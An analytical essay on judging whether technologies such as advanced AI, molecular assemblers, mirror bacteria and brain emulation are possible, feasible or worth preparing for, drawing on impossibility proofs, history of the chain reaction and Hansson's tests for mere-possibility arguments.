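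They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who works under ideal conditions. She has a source, *D*, of examples of human behaviour. Each example pairs a situation *s*, written as a string of *n* bits, with something that a person might do in it. The examples contain no errors, and she may use any learning method, including ones that nobody has invented yet. She has to find an algorithm *A*, described by a program of no more than *K* bits, that satisfies

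Pr[*A*(*s*) ∈ *B*ₛ] ≥ |*B*ₛ|/|*B*| + ε(*n*)

Here *B* is the set of all possible behaviours and *B*ₛ is the set of behaviours that a person might show in situation *s*. The fraction is the success rate of guessing at random, and ε(*n*) is the margin by which *A* must beat it. The margin can be tiny, as long as it shrinks no faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of *n*. Suppose every situation calls for a yes or a no, only one of which is human-like, and the margin is 1/*n*². With situations of 100 bits, an algorithm that is right 50.01% of the time passes. Dr. Ingenia only has to succeed with a probability that isn't negligible.

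Van Rooij and colleagues then prove that no fast method can do this. They start from a puzzle called Perfect-vs-Chance. Someone supplies a source of bit strings, each labelled 0 or 1, and promises that one of two things is true: either a small, efficient program predicts every label correctly, or no program of that size does noticeably better than a coin toss. The task is to find out which. It sounds easy, but Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that it is intractable, given standard assumptions of the same kind as P ≠ NP. The rest of the proof is by contradiction:

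1. Suppose that Dr. Ingenia has a fast learning method that works.
2. Run it on the examples from a Perfect-vs-Chance puzzle, treating strings as situations and labels as behaviours.
3. Test the resulting algorithm on fresh examples. Repeat this several times and keep the best algorithm.
4. If that algorithm clearly beats a coin toss, answer that a perfect program exists. Otherwise answer that none does.
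5. This procedure would solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, which Hirahara showed to be impossible. So Dr. Ingenia has no such method.

They conclude from this that any AI built in the next few decades is "astronomically unlikely" to resemble a human mind, and that systems which seem to resemble one are decoys.

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, finds the mistake in the step that runs Dr. Ingenia's method on the puzzle. Her method only had to work on human behaviour, but the labels in a Perfect-vs-Chance puzzle can come from almost anywhere. They could be the output of a cryptographic hash function, which programmers design so that nobody can work backwards from it. A method that learned human behaviour perfectly might fail on such labels, and its failure would not show that human behaviour is unlearnable. The proof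 works only if *D* can be any source that a computer can sample from quickly, but then it shows only that some functions are unlearnable, which computer scientists have known since the 1980s.

Guerzhoy shows the error in the proof by replacing "human behaviour" with "the correct labels for the photographs in ImageNet", a standard collection of images. The mathematics stays the same, so the proof would also show that no machine can feasibly learn to classify those photographs, a task neural networks have done well since 2012. It would even rule out learning to tell bright images from dark ones.

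SE Gyges makes a similar objection in the blog post *Counting Arguments and AI*, saying that the argument depends on the number of possible situations, about 10²⁷⁰ in a fifteen-minute conversation, and would also rule out the autocorrect on a phone. This misdescribes the proof, which turns one problem into another and doesn't count situations. But the post is right that human behaviour has a great deal of structure and that learning methods work by exploiting structure.

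Repairing the proof would require a mathematical definition of human behaviour, which nobody has. One attempt would start from the fact that people can carry out almost any algorithm with pen and paper, including ones that encrypt messages. No machine could learn to predict messages encrypted with a secret random key if its training data left out the key. But another person without the key could not predict them either, so this failure would not put the machine below human level. Guerzhoy adds that he has not proved the opposite, that machines can feasibly learn to be human-like.

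Van Rooij and colleagues anticipated the objection that existing systems already seem human-like, and they answer that such systems fail rigorous tests. That may be true of a particular system, but it doesn't address Guerzhoy's complaint that nothing in the theorem is specific to people. *Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence*, a June 2026 article from the same group, repeats the result as established and doesn't address the complaint either.

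Even if the theorem were sound, it would also be of limited use for studying society, because it is about imitating people. AlphaGo Zero learned Go without any examples of human play, and nobody needed its moves to be human-like. A system that does a radiologist's job by unfamiliar means still competes with radiologists, even though it may mislead cognitive scientists about how people think.

### Complex systems

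Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith base their argument on the brain itself. In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022) they compare artificial general intelligence to a perpetual motion machine. Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, reconstructs their reasoning in eight steps, of which these matter most:

1. The human brain is a complex system.
2. It is mathematically impossible to build a model that reliably predicts what a complex system will do.
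3. The only way to engineer human-level intelligence is to emulate the brain in software, which requires such a model.
4. So nobody can engineer human-level intelligence.

In their sense, a complex system's next state depends on much more than the last step or two, and averaging its behaviour over time and space loses information. They conclude that no statistical model can fit such a system, and that there is no stable body of conversation from which engineers could draw adequate training data.

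Rapaport's main reply is that "impossible" could mean either that no mathematics known today can model complex systems or that no mathematics ever could. Landgrebe and Smith need the stronger claim, but their evidence supports only the weaker one. They often concede this in their own wording, as when they write of "any existing form of mathematics". They offer no impossibility proof like Turing's, which derives a contradiction from the assumption that a program could decide, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. Instead, they cite the opinions of the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg to rule out a future revolution in mathematics. The comparison with perpetual motion also fails, because the laws of thermodynamics forbid perpetual motion, while Landgrebe and Smith name no law that forbids intelligent machines.

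This reply is correct, but the possibility of new mathematics is no evidence that anyone will discover it. A better reply challenges the premise that engineers need a predictive model. Landgrebe and Smith count steam engines among the complex systems, and engineers built those without being able to predict every swirl of steam. Evolution produced brains without using any mathematical model. Landgrebe and Smith also object that an approximate model of a complex system diverges exponentially from the real system. But a second copy of the same noisy brain would diverge from the original in the same way, and it could still hold a sensible conversation.

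Rapaport adds that they ask more of machines than of people. They want self-driving cars to have the kind of reliability that mathematical proof provides, although society lets people drive without anything like it.

One of their claims could be tested directly. They wrote that nobody could even begin to collect the data needed to train a neural network to respond appropriately throughout any conversation. In July 2023, Rapaport remarked that ChatGPT arguably already responded this way.

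### The Chinese Room

John Searle's 1980 argument belongs in Guerzhoy's last category, because it denies that understanding is a matter of computation. Searle imagines a man who knows no Chinese, alone in a room with a book of rules for manipulating Chinese characters. People outside pass in questions in Chinese. The man follows the rules and passes back answers so good that they take him for a native speaker, but he still understands no Chinese. Searle concludes that running a program is not enough for understanding, because a computer running a program does only what the man does.

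Philosophers have argued about this ever since, and some reply that the whole room understands Chinese even though the man does not. The dispute hardly matters for AI's effects on society, because those depend on the answers, which Searle grants are perfect. He also didn't think that being a machine rules out understanding, since Rapaport quotes him as accepting that our bodies and brains are machines.

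Writers sometimes combine a claim about understanding with a claim about behaviour, and the two should be assessed separately. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in 2020 that a system trained only on text cannot in principle learn meaning. They also predicted that the language model GPT-2 could not correctly complete the phrase "Three plus five equals", and said they would argue the same of any model trained purely on text. Guerzhoy points out that GPT-2's successor, GPT-3, could do this, which counts against the prediction. It does not refute the claim about meaning, because no correct sum could. For the same reason, an employer or a regulator cannot use that claim to predict what the next model will be able to do.

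### How evolution managed it

Guerzhoy also has a general reply to people who think that human-level language is intractable. People speak, and if physicalism is true, physical processes on Earth produced them. If producing such creatures is intractable assuming P ≠ NP, then either P = NP or the appearance of people was an exponentially unlikely accident. Few computer scientists believe that P = NP, but Guerzhoy thinks it is easier to believe than the accident.

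The dilemma leaves out some options. Intractability describes how the computation needed to solve a problem grows as the problem gets larger without limit, but a human brain has a fixed size. Evolution could have solved this one case without solving every case, just as engineers train useful networks although training is NP-hard. That requires neither P = NP nor extraordinary luck. Guerzhoy makes the same point against van Rooij and colleagues, noting that a hard class of problems can contain easy members.

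Evolution also had billions of years and a whole planet of organisms to work with. A search on that scale might succeed by ordinary means and still need more resources than any laboratory has. Dr. Ingenia's task is also different, because she has to reproduce a given pattern of behaviour from examples, whereas evolution kept whatever survived, with no pattern to copy. Someone could therefore consistently hold that her task is intractable and that evolution's was not.

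The accident is also less absurd than it looks, for the same reason that human existence is weak evidence against the luck hypothesis in Chalmers's evolutionary argument.

The dilemma shows only that anyone who claims that no physical process can feasibly produce human-level language has to explain how one did. Someone who claims only that training on text cannot produce it doesn't have to explain this.

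### Two questions for any impossibility proof

An analyst can first test a new argument that advanced AI is impossible by asking whether it would also rule out brains. This test weakens Fodor's argument from the frame problem, which is the problem of working out which of one's beliefs a new event affects. The general problem is intractable, but people manage without solving it exactly, and a machine might do the same.

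The analyst should then ask whether the argument covers all machines or only one method. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that single-layer perceptrons, an early kind of neural network, cannot compute certain simple functions, such as whether exactly one of two inputs is on. The proof is sound, and the existence of brains doesn't refute it, but networks with more layers compute that function easily. The proof gave funders in 1969 a good reason to stop paying for single-layer perceptrons, but no reason to conclude that machines would never matter to society.

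An argument that ended the inquiry would have to rule out every kind of machine but not brains, so it would need to identify something brains have that nobody could ever build. Of the arguments above, Penrose's comes closest, and even his allows a machine that uses the brain's own physics. But the failure of these arguments doesn't show that anyone can build advanced AI. Guerzhoy expects that if a system with human-level language ever arrives, someone will demonstrate it before anyone proves that it is possible.

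## Asking whether anyone could build it

A demonstration proves that people can build a technology, but it comes too late for a funder who must decide beforehand whether to study the consequences. The funder needs a way to distinguish technologies that nobody has built yet from those that nobody ever will. As Nordmann complained, futurists do not try to make this distinction and assume engineers can make whatever physics permits.

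Nordmann quotes the logician Alasdair Urquhart, who drew a similar distinction for computers. A program that passes for a person in conversation exists as a mathematical object, since it could be a list with a sensible reply for every possible situation. But about 10²⁷⁰ situations can arise in fifteen minutes of conversation, and the observable universe has only about 10⁸⁰ atoms, so nobody could build the list.

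In *Against nanoethics*, a post on his blog Soft Machines, the physicist Richard Jones describes Nordmann's proposed remedy. Nordmann wanted a scientific academy to work out whether molecular manufacturing, building products molecule by molecule, is a real possibility. He also wanted scientists to have the courage to distinguish publicly between what is physically possible and what is technically feasible. The request is fair, but scientists can't always tell the two apart.

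### Deutsch's principle

David Deutsch thinks there is much less distance between the physically possible and the achievable. Deutsch (2012), in *Constructor Theory*, calls a task possible if the laws of nature set no limit, short of perfection, on how accurately something could perform it. He then argues that the right knowledge is enough to get any possible task done:

1. Suppose that no law of nature forbids a task, but that nobody could ever carry it out, whatever they knew.
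2. Then there must be an obstacle that no knowledge could overcome.
3. A true statement that such an obstacle exists would itself be a law of nature.
4. That law would forbid the task, which contradicts the supposition.

It doesn't count against the principle if nobody ever happens to perform the task, or if people lack the knowledge or wealth to do it. Deutsch calls the second kind of obstacle "parochial". For example, anyone can open a safe if they know the combination, but this is little help to a person who doesn't know it. Nordmann is asking about these parochial obstacles, so he and Deutsch can both be right.

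Adding a deadline and a budget does not help either. The newsletter *Travelling at the speed of light* quotes a passage from Deutsch's book *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) in which time and resources are part of the task. On this view, "build a human-level machine by 2040 for $100 billion" is either forbidden by the laws of nature or achievable with the right knowledge. The principle gives no way to find out which. If the task is achievable, somebody still has to discover the knowledge before 2040.

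Deutsch's example of turning hydrogen into gold shows that something possible can still be extremely expensive. He sketches a machine that would do it with a particle accelerator, powered by nuclear fusion if necessary. In 1980 the chemist Glenn Seaborg and his colleagues used an accelerator to turn a tiny amount of bismuth into gold, and Seaborg estimated that making gold this way would cost more than a quadrillion dollars an ounce. By Deutsch's standard, the mountain of gold the size of Manhattan might be possible, since people could make the gold that the Earth lacks.

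Step 3 of the argument is open to challenge. Deutsch supports it with the claim that every regularity in nature has an explanation, but anyone who thinks some regularities are brute facts can reject that claim. He also says that the principles of his theory may be false.

The principle is still useful for judging expert opinion. Deutsch points out that people have disputed the possibility of aeroplanes, nuclear power, controlled fusion and quantum computers, more from intuition than from science. He says a valid argument that something is impossible must ultimately rely on a law of nature. An expert who says a technology will never be built should therefore be able to name that law, whereas a prediction that it won't be built for fifty years is a claim about obstacles specific to our circumstances and needs evidence about those obstacles.

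### Exploratory engineering

In a lecture in December 1959, the physicist Richard Feynman showed how to get more out of the laws of physics than a bare "possible". He asked whether anyone could write all 24 volumes of the Encyclopaedia Britannica on the head of a pin. A pinhead is a sixteenth of an inch across. Enlarged 25,000 times, it would have about the same area as all of the encyclopaedia's pages, so the text would have to shrink by that factor. The finest dots in the printed pictures are about 1/120 of an inch across, which gives:

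Width of one dot on the pin: 1/120 inch ÷ 25,000 ≈ 8 nanometres ≈ 32 atoms

Area of one dot on the pin: 32 × 32 ≈ 1,000 atoms

A thousand atoms are plenty to make a visible mark, so the pin has enough room. *Exploratory Engineering in AI* (Muehlhauser and Hibbard, 2014) describes Feynman as treating known physical law as the limit on technology and ignoring the limits of the laboratory tools of his day. In 2007, scientists in Haifa printed the whole Hebrew Bible on an area smaller than a pinhead.

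Eric Drexler, the engineer who did most to promote molecular manufacturing, later named this kind of work exploratory engineering. The engineer designs a device that present tools cannot make, using only well-tested physics, and calculates how it would perform. Where a number is uncertain, the engineer assumes a pessimistic value and leaves a wide safety margin. For example, if a part might have only a third of its calculated strength, the engineer can specify one ten times stronger than it needs to be. Such margins would make an ordinary product too expensive to compete, but nobody is going to manufacture the exploratory design. Its purpose is to show that engineers with better tools could do at least this well.

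Spaceflight is a good example. In 1903 the Russian schoolteacher Konstantin Tsiolkovsky published an equation for the speed that a rocket gains by burning fuel:

speed gained = exhaust speed × ln(starting mass ÷ final mass)

An object in a low orbit travels at about 7.8 kilometres a second. If a rocket's exhaust leaves at 3 kilometres a second, the starting mass must be about 13 times the final mass, and more in practice because of gravity and air resistance. That is difficult but plausible, especially for a rocket that drops its empty tanks on the way up. Anyone who accepted the rocket equation in 1903 had good reason to think that chemical fuel could put something into orbit. But they could not have used it to predict that this would happen in 1957, or that military missile programmes would pay for the rockets.

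Exploratory engineering therefore shows what a machine could do once it existed, but not how to make the tools needed to build it, when it would be built, or what it would cost. Its safety margins protect against errors in the numbers used in the calculation, but not against an effect that the engineer left out.

Muehlhauser and Hibbard, who also extend the method to mathematical models of AI, recommend it partly because of its record, which includes spaceflight, Alan Turing's description of the computer and research on quantum computers. Most of these examples are successes. A fair test would also need a list of sound designs that never produced a working technology, which is much harder to compile.

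### The chain reaction

On 11 September 1933, Ernest Rutherford, the discoverer of the atomic nucleus, told a meeting of scientists in Leicester that anyone who expected to get power from transforming atoms was talking "moonshine". He had good reasons. The year before, John Cockcroft and Ernest Walton had split lithium nuclei in his laboratory by firing protons at them. Each split released about 17 million electronvolts (MeV), far more than the energy of the proton that caused it. But nuclei are tiny and repel protons, and at 0.25 MeV only about one proton in a billion split a nucleus:

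Energy in: 1,000,000,000 × 0.25 MeV = 250,000,000 MeV

Energy out: 17 MeV

The experimenters got back less than a ten-millionth of the energy they put in. Rutherford was right about this method, but he mistakenly generalised from it.

The physicist Leo Szilard read about the speech in The Times and thought of another method while walking through London. Neutrons, which James Chadwick had discovered in 1932, have no electric charge, so nuclei do not repel them. If some element gave off two neutrons whenever it absorbed one, the number of neutrons would double with each generation. After 80 doublings, one neutron would become about 10²⁴, roughly half the number of atoms in a kilogram of uranium.

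Szilard applied for a patent in 1934 and later assigned it to the British Admiralty to keep it secret. But he did not know which element would work, and the ones he tried did not. Also in 1934, Enrico Fermi's group in Rome bombarded uranium with neutrons and split it without realising it. On 21 December 1938 Szilard wrote to the Admiralty to give up the patent. That week in Berlin, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann were reporting that uranium bombarded with neutrons had produced barium, which has little more than half of uranium's mass. Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch worked out that the nucleus had split.

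Fermi at first called a chain reaction in uranium a remote possibility. When the physicist Isidor Rabi asked what he meant, Fermi said about 10%, and Rabi replied that 10% is not remote if it means that we may die of it. By the spring of 1939, teams in Paris and New York had found that a splitting uranium nucleus releases enough neutrons to split others. Fermi's team started the first reactor, in Chicago, on 2 December 1942, and the United States tested an atomic bomb in July 1945.

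The laws of nature were the same in 1933 and in 1939, so physical possibility cannot explain why a government would have been sensible to ignore Szilard's idea in one year and foolish to ignore it in the other. Four questions bring out what had changed:

1. Are the components known?
2. Can anyone name the intermediate steps?
3. Does someone have the motive and the money?
4. Would the warning time be shorter than the time needed to prepare?

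In 1933 nobody knew of an element that multiplied neutrons, which was the essential component. The only step Szilard could name was to test the elements one by one, and he had little money to do it. By the summer of 1939 physicists knew the element and could list the remaining steps, such as finding a material to slow the neutrons and making it pure enough. Governments that expected a war had the motive and money to pursue those steps.

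The question about warning time concerns how long others can safely wait before preparing for a technology, rather than whether people will build it. The first nuclear bomb came six and a half years after the discovery of fission. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force in 1970, 31 years after physicists published the discovery.

### Molecular manufacturing

Drexler proposed machines called assemblers, which would build products by holding reactive molecules in exactly the right places. He described them in *Engines of Creation* (1986) and worked out designs in *Nanosystems* (1992). Richard Smalley, who shared a Nobel Prize for discovering ball-shaped carbon molecules, argued in Scientific American in 2001 that assemblers could not work. He wrote that a chemical reaction involves a dozen or so neighbouring atoms, and that a machine would need a finger to control each of them.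 He argued that because the fingers would also be made of atoms, they would be too fat to fit into the space and too sticky to release the atoms they moved.

Drexler replied that his designs had no such fingers. A tool would hold one reactive molecule and press it against the product. He pointed out that ribosomes, the cell's protein factories, already do something similar when they put molecules together in a programmed order. In an exchange that Chemical & Engineering News published in December 2003, Smalley answered that ribosomes and enzymes work in water, which limits what they can make, and that no living thing makes a steel beam or a silicon chip. Drexler said that assemblers would use a different chemistry, without water.

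The ribosome shows that programmed assembly of proteins in water is possible, but not that a machine could assemble diamond in a vacuum, which is closer to what Drexler had designed. Smalley described difficulties in chemistry but named no law of nature that assemblers would break, so by Deutsch's standard he had not shown that they were impossible. Drexler's work had the usual weakness of exploratory engineering, because a detailed design for an assembler does not show how to make the first one without an assembler.

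In one of two expert reviews, the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering reported in 2004 that they had found no evidence in the peer-reviewed literature that such machines were possible, and no interest in building them among mainstream scientists or in industry. They advised the British government to concentrate on the safety of manufactured nanoparticles, which companies were already selling.

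In 2006, the US National Research Council found that theorists could calculate the speed, error rate and efficiency of such a system, but that nobody could predict with confidence what engineers would eventually achieve or reliably identify the best line of research. The council recommended funding experiments that would connect the theoretical models to something a laboratory could demonstrate.

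Nordmann had wanted roughly this kind of academy report, but it shows that his remedy can leave the question open. The experts looked carefully and still could not say whether molecular manufacturing was technically possible. Their advice to run experiments on positioning molecules suited this uncertainty, because a few such experiments are cheap and would improve the next estimate. Nobody has built an assembler in the forty years since *Engines of Creation*.

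### Mirror bacteria

Many biological molecules can exist in two forms that are mirror images, like a left and a right hand. All known life uses right-handed building blocks for DNA and left-handed ones for proteins. A mirror bacterium would have every such molecule reversed. Evolution could not produce one from existing life, because it proceeds in small steps and would have to reverse all of the molecules at once.

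Scientists are confident that mirror bacteria are physically possible, because the laws behind chemistry treat mirror images alike for every practical purpose. *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, Science, December 2024) says that mirror bacteria left to themselves with suitable nutrients would function exactly as natural ones do. They would be dangerous in contact with other life, because immune systems recognise bacteria largely by the shapes of their molecules, and the viruses that keep ordinary bacteria in check could not infect mirror bacteria. Adamala and colleagues "cannot rule out" that a mirror bacterium would spread through many ecosystems and kill a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans.

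By itself, "cannot rule out" would be another argument from mere possibility. But the 38 authors also cite experiments in which mirror proteins resisted being cut into the pieces that immune systems need, and failed to trigger antibodies reliably. They note that many common bacteria, including *E. coli*, grow well on nutrients that have no handedness. Most of the authors began as sceptics about the danger, and some had hoped to create mirror bacteria themselves, which makes their warning more credible than one from people with nothing to lose by it.

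They judge that the capability is probably at least ten years away and would need large investments. Two of them, writing in Think Global Health in 2025, gave a range of 10 to 30 years. Chemists can already make working mirror proteins and strands of mirror DNA or RNA thousands of units long, but the smallest genome that supports an independently living bacterium in the laboratory has about 530,000 units. Ireland (2026) explains in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* that chemists cannot yet make mirror versions of the large structures that assemble the other parts of a cell. Nobody has yet made even an ordinary living bacterium from non-living parts.

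However, the steps are easy to name. One route is to learn how to build an ordinary bacterium from synthetic parts, then do the same with mirrored parts. Another is to engineer a living bacterium to make mirror molecules and gradually convert it. Scientists with other goals are doing much of this work, because mirror proteins last longer in the body and may make good drugs. At the end of 2025, the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, a group of experts set up after the warning, cautioned that such research could unintentionally make mirror life possible.

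Adamala and colleagues recommended that nobody be allowed to do research aimed at creating mirror bacteria, and that governments act to prevent the production of complete mirror genomes and complete sets of mirror proteins. They asked for no new limits on mirror drugs. Such a strong response to a distant technology makes sense partly because they found few benefits of mirror bacteria that people could not get in other ways.

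The warning had an immediate effect. After a meeting at Asilomar in California in February 2025, nearly 100 researchers, funders and policymakers signed a statement that nobody should create mirror life unless future research convincingly shows that it would pose no severe risk. Two contributors to Think Global Health wrote that, as far as they knew, all research with that goal had stopped, although the European Union, the United States and China had funded such projects, some as recently as 2019. The National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026) records a workshop on the subject. In March 2026 the UN's scientific advisory board concluded that the ability to develop mirror life was growing, and it has urged governments to set policy well before anyone can create it.

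The Congressional Research Service's *Mirror Life* reports that some researchers are not convinced of the case for alarms and moratoriums so long before anyone has shown that mirror life is feasible or documented a threat. They have some reason to doubt the harm, because nobody can test a mirror bacterium without making one. But waiting for proof of feasibility could leave too little time to act. Adamala and colleagues argue that once somebody has made a mirror bacterium with built-in safeguards, others could remove the safeguards fairly easily, and that no countermeasure could cover whole ecosystems.

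Preparation would be slow as well. *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* (Kalra, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) advises the United States to start in parallel on measures with long lead times, such as laws and treaties. The first proposed test for detecting mirror life, which relies on how light from a sample twists, appeared only in November 2026. *Scientists Fear 'Mirror Life' Could End Humanity* (Nield, 2026) reports that the test's inventors have not yet tried it.

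### Brain emulation

Chalmers's argument for machine intelligence assumed that people would one day be able to emulate a brain. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) assesses how close they are to doing so. It distinguishes an emulation, which reproduces the brain processes that cause behaviour, from a simulation, which only has to produce similar outputs. A language model trained on someone's diary is a simulation. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it would probably invent one, whereas a faithful emulation of the writer's brain would retrieve the memory or report that it was gone.

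Emulating a brain requires a map of its neurons and their connections, recordings of the neurons' activity, and a computer model that fits both. Mapping has advanced the most. Scientists have mapped the 302 neurons of the worm *C. elegans* and the whole brains of several adult fruit flies, and they are correcting maps of the brains of young zebrafish. In September 2026, Januszewski and Jain announced a map of a male fly's entire central nervous system (*5 amazing visuals show how the male fruit fly's brain map*). It includes more than 166,000 neurons (TechSpot, *Google mapped a fly's nervous system*, 2026).

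The cost of a map has fallen from an estimated $16,500 per neuron for the worm to about $100 for recent zebrafish. Mammals are harder. Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer*, cites a 2023 estimate for a mouse, which has 70 million neurons. Taking the pictures would cost $200 million to $300 million, and paying people to correct the computer's tracing would cost another $7 billion to $21 billion:

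Correcting a mouse map: $7–21 billion ÷ 70 million neurons = $100–300 per neuron

Correcting a human map at that price: $100–300 × 100 billion neurons = $10–30 trillion

Better software could greatly reduce this cost, because most of it is human labour. But even after another hundredfold fall, the corrections alone would cost $100 billion to $300 billion.

A brain map is also far from enough to build an emulation. Zanichelli and colleagues report that nobody has recorded every signal from even 90% of the neurons in any animal's brain at once. Most maps leave out the molecules that determine how strongly one neuron affects another, and scientists cannot yet infer what a neuron does from its shape and connections. They also don't know which details an emulation can safely omit. Computing power is a smaller problem. Researchers have run greatly simplified models with nearly as many neurons as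 a human brain, and the main hardware limits on emulating mammal brains are memory and the speed of connections between chips.

The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* says that faithful models of brains with under a million neurons, such as a fly's or a bee's, may be possible within the decade for a few hundred million dollars. The Allen Institute, a Seattle research institute that contributed to the report, writes that scientists now expect human brain emulation to happen eventually, probably in a few decades. These estimates come from people who work in the field, and its history suggests caution. The Blue Brain project began in 2005, and its goals later became part of the EU's Human Brain Project, which had about €1 billion to spend over ten years. It produced useful tools and data, but several of its original goals proved harder to reach than expected.

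Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on brain emulation. There are reasons to pursue it, including understanding memory and testing psychiatric drugs, but funders have not provided anything like the money a human emulation would take. Outsiders would probably have plenty of warning, because an emulated mouse should come well before an emulated person. The warning would be shorter if AI took over correcting brain maps, which is now the largest expense.

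### How the cases score

The answers for each case, at the date when people had to decide, were roughly these:

| Case | Components known? | Steps named? | Motive and money? | Warning shorter than preparation? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain reaction, 1933 | No, the element was missing | Only a search through the elements | Motive, but little money | Yes, as it turned out |
| Chain reaction, 1939 | Yes | Yes | Yes, from governments | Yes |
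| Molecular manufacturing, 2006 | Partly | Some, but experts could not judge them | Motive, but little money | Nobody could tell |
| Mirror bacteria, 2024 | Partly | Yes, by two routes | Some, until the warning | Probably |
| Brain emulation, 2025 | Partly | Yes, through larger and larger brains | Motive, but far too little money | Probably not |

The 1933 chain reaction is the most troubling case in the table. A careful funder would have answered the first three questions as the table does and refused Szilard a large programme. That would have been reasonable on the evidence of the time, even though the first reactor was only nine years away. A small study would have been easier to justify. In 1934 Fermi's group used modest equipment to bombard some 60 elements, including uranium, with neutrons. The same experiments might have revealed fission four years early if the group had had one more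 question in mind.

Mirror bacteria and brain emulation have similar scores on components and steps, but they call for different responses. Restricting mirror bacteria now is reasonable because people would lose little and a warning might come too late. Restricting brain emulation now would hold back neuroscience to prevent something that people could probably see coming years ahead. In the meantime, a small group could usefully study its social effects, which Zanichelli and colleagues deliberately leave out.

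The questions can also mislead when there is more than one way to build a technology. Rutherford's arithmetic ruled out power from proton beams but not from neutrons. Similarly, the enormous cost of mapping a human brain is a good reason to expect that no one will emulate one soon, but not to expect that no one will build advanced AI, because engineers may do that without copying a brain.

Since one discovery can change the answers within weeks, a funder who turns down a programme should write down which discovery would reverse the decision and watch for it, which costs almost nothing. For Szilard's idea, the discovery was an element that releases more neutrons than it absorbs. For mirror bacteria, it might be an ordinary bacterium built entirely from non-living parts, and for brain emulation, a model of a worm that correctly predicts the animal's behaviour when experimenters switch off neurons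 of their choice.

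## Checking that the possibility supports one conclusion and not its opposite

A funder who concludes that somebody may one day build the technology still has to decide what follows from that, and people often draw opposite conclusions from the same possibility. For example, the possibility of tiny medical devices might be a reason to develop them quickly, because they could clear blocked arteries, or a reason not to develop them at all, because they could turn out to be toxic.

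Hansson (2005), in *Great Uncertainty About Small Things*, worked out how to test such arguments without assigning probabilities. Risk analysts estimate the chances of well-defined accidents with well-known machines, such as a bomb going off by mistake. But in the nanotechnology debate of the early 2000s, nobody knew which of the devices under discussion engineers could make, what they would look like or how people would react to them. Hansson uses the term "great uncertainty" for situations like this, where people lack the probabilities and may not even know all the options and outcomes.

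### Arguments from "can"

A mere possibility argument can be negative or positive. The negative form goes:

1. A can lead to B.
2. B ought not to happen.
3. So nobody should do A.

In the positive form B ought to happen, so people should do A.

Some of these arguments are good. Hansson imagines a visitor to an arms factory who picks up a newly finished pistol, puts it to his head and is about to pull the trigger for fun. Someone tells him to stop because it may be loaded. Nobody has any reason to think it is, but he should still put it down. The warning about toxic medical devices is less persuasive, because abandoning the devices could also lead to deaths, whereas the visitor loses nothing by putting down the pistol.

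When people are challenged for citing a mere possibility, they often give a probability instead. In another of Hansson's examples, a smoker who hears that cigarettes can kill replies that newspapers have said the same about eggs, meat and milk. The answer is that about half of smokers die early because of smoking. Everitt and colleagues strengthened their argument in the same way by adding that AGI has more than a small probability of occurring. Hansson's tests are for cases where nobody has such a figure.

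The main difficulty is that anyone can make an unlimited number of these arguments. Almost any action might start a quarrel that eventually leads to a war, and so might doing nothing. The possibilities raised in a public debate are therefore a small and often biased sample. Hansson (2020), in *Neuroethics for Fantasyland or for the Clinic?*, warns that the bias is worst when one side has more money or passion than the other, because the possibilities people hear about then all seem to point the same way.

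### The test of alternative effects

One remedy is to look for an opposite effect of the same action. Someone who wants to defeat a negative argument by this test has to find an effect, B′, that meets two conditions:

1. If people do A, B′ is no less plausible than B.
2. Bringing about B′ is at least as urgent as preventing B.

"No less plausible" includes cases where nobody can tell which effect is more plausible, so the objector doesn't need evidence that B′ is likely. If the two effects are also equally urgent, the arguments cancel out. To conclude that people should do A, the objector has to show that B′ matters more. The test also works on positive arguments, where B′ is something bad.

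Hansson applies this check to the fear that armies will attack with insect-sized flying robots. The same robots could gather intelligence, and if countries that know more about each other are less likely to fight, the robots might prevent wars. Someone who holds the fear can answer that terrorists could use the robots too, and an objector can reply that robot spies would make it harder for terrorists to hide. Hansson leaves the dispute unresolved, but by this point both sides have had to state assumptions they could otherwise have left unstated, for example about whether better weapons make war more likely.

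### The test of alternative causes

The other test is whether the outcome is just as plausible without the technology. Critics of nanotechnology warned of a "nano divide" between people who have it and people who don't. The world already has such divides in sanitation, medicine and computing, and any useful new technology might create another, including one funded in place of nanotechnology. The divide is therefore no reason to reject nanotechnology in particular.

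Promised benefits can fail the same test. Enthusiasts said that nanotechnology could provide cheap ways to desalinate seawater, but biotechnology might too, or something nobody has thought of. Hansson says that without a credible outline of how nanotechnology would do it, the hope is at most a reason to fund science in general.

Hansson also lets the objector use a different outcome, B′, if it is as bad as B and at least as plausible without A as B is with A. Taken literally, this goes too far, because it would defeat even the warning about the pistol. A man who puts the pistol down may still die of a heart attack within the year, and that is at least as plausible as a newly finished pistol being loaded. But he may have the heart attack whether or not he pulls the trigger, so that risk is no reason to pull it. The objector should use only outcomes that become more plausible if people refuse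 to do A. This restriction fits Hansson's own rule that people should ignore effects that are equally possible either way.

The philosopher Gregor Betz has a more general reservation about such arguments. In *Accounting for Possibilities in Decision Making* (2016), Betz calls them weak and preliminary because each side mentions only some of the possible effects, and suggests treating them as steps towards a fuller argument. That seems right, since a tie between two bare possibilities is a reason to investigate further, and doing so may break the tie.

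### Polywater and the five steps

Hansson later combined the tests with other checks in a procedure of five steps:

1. Look for mere possibility arguments that point in different directions.
2. Have scientists examine them, which may refute some and make others more specific.
3. Apply the two tests to those that remain.
4. Judge how serious the remaining possibilities are.
5. Imagine looking back on the decision from various possible futures.

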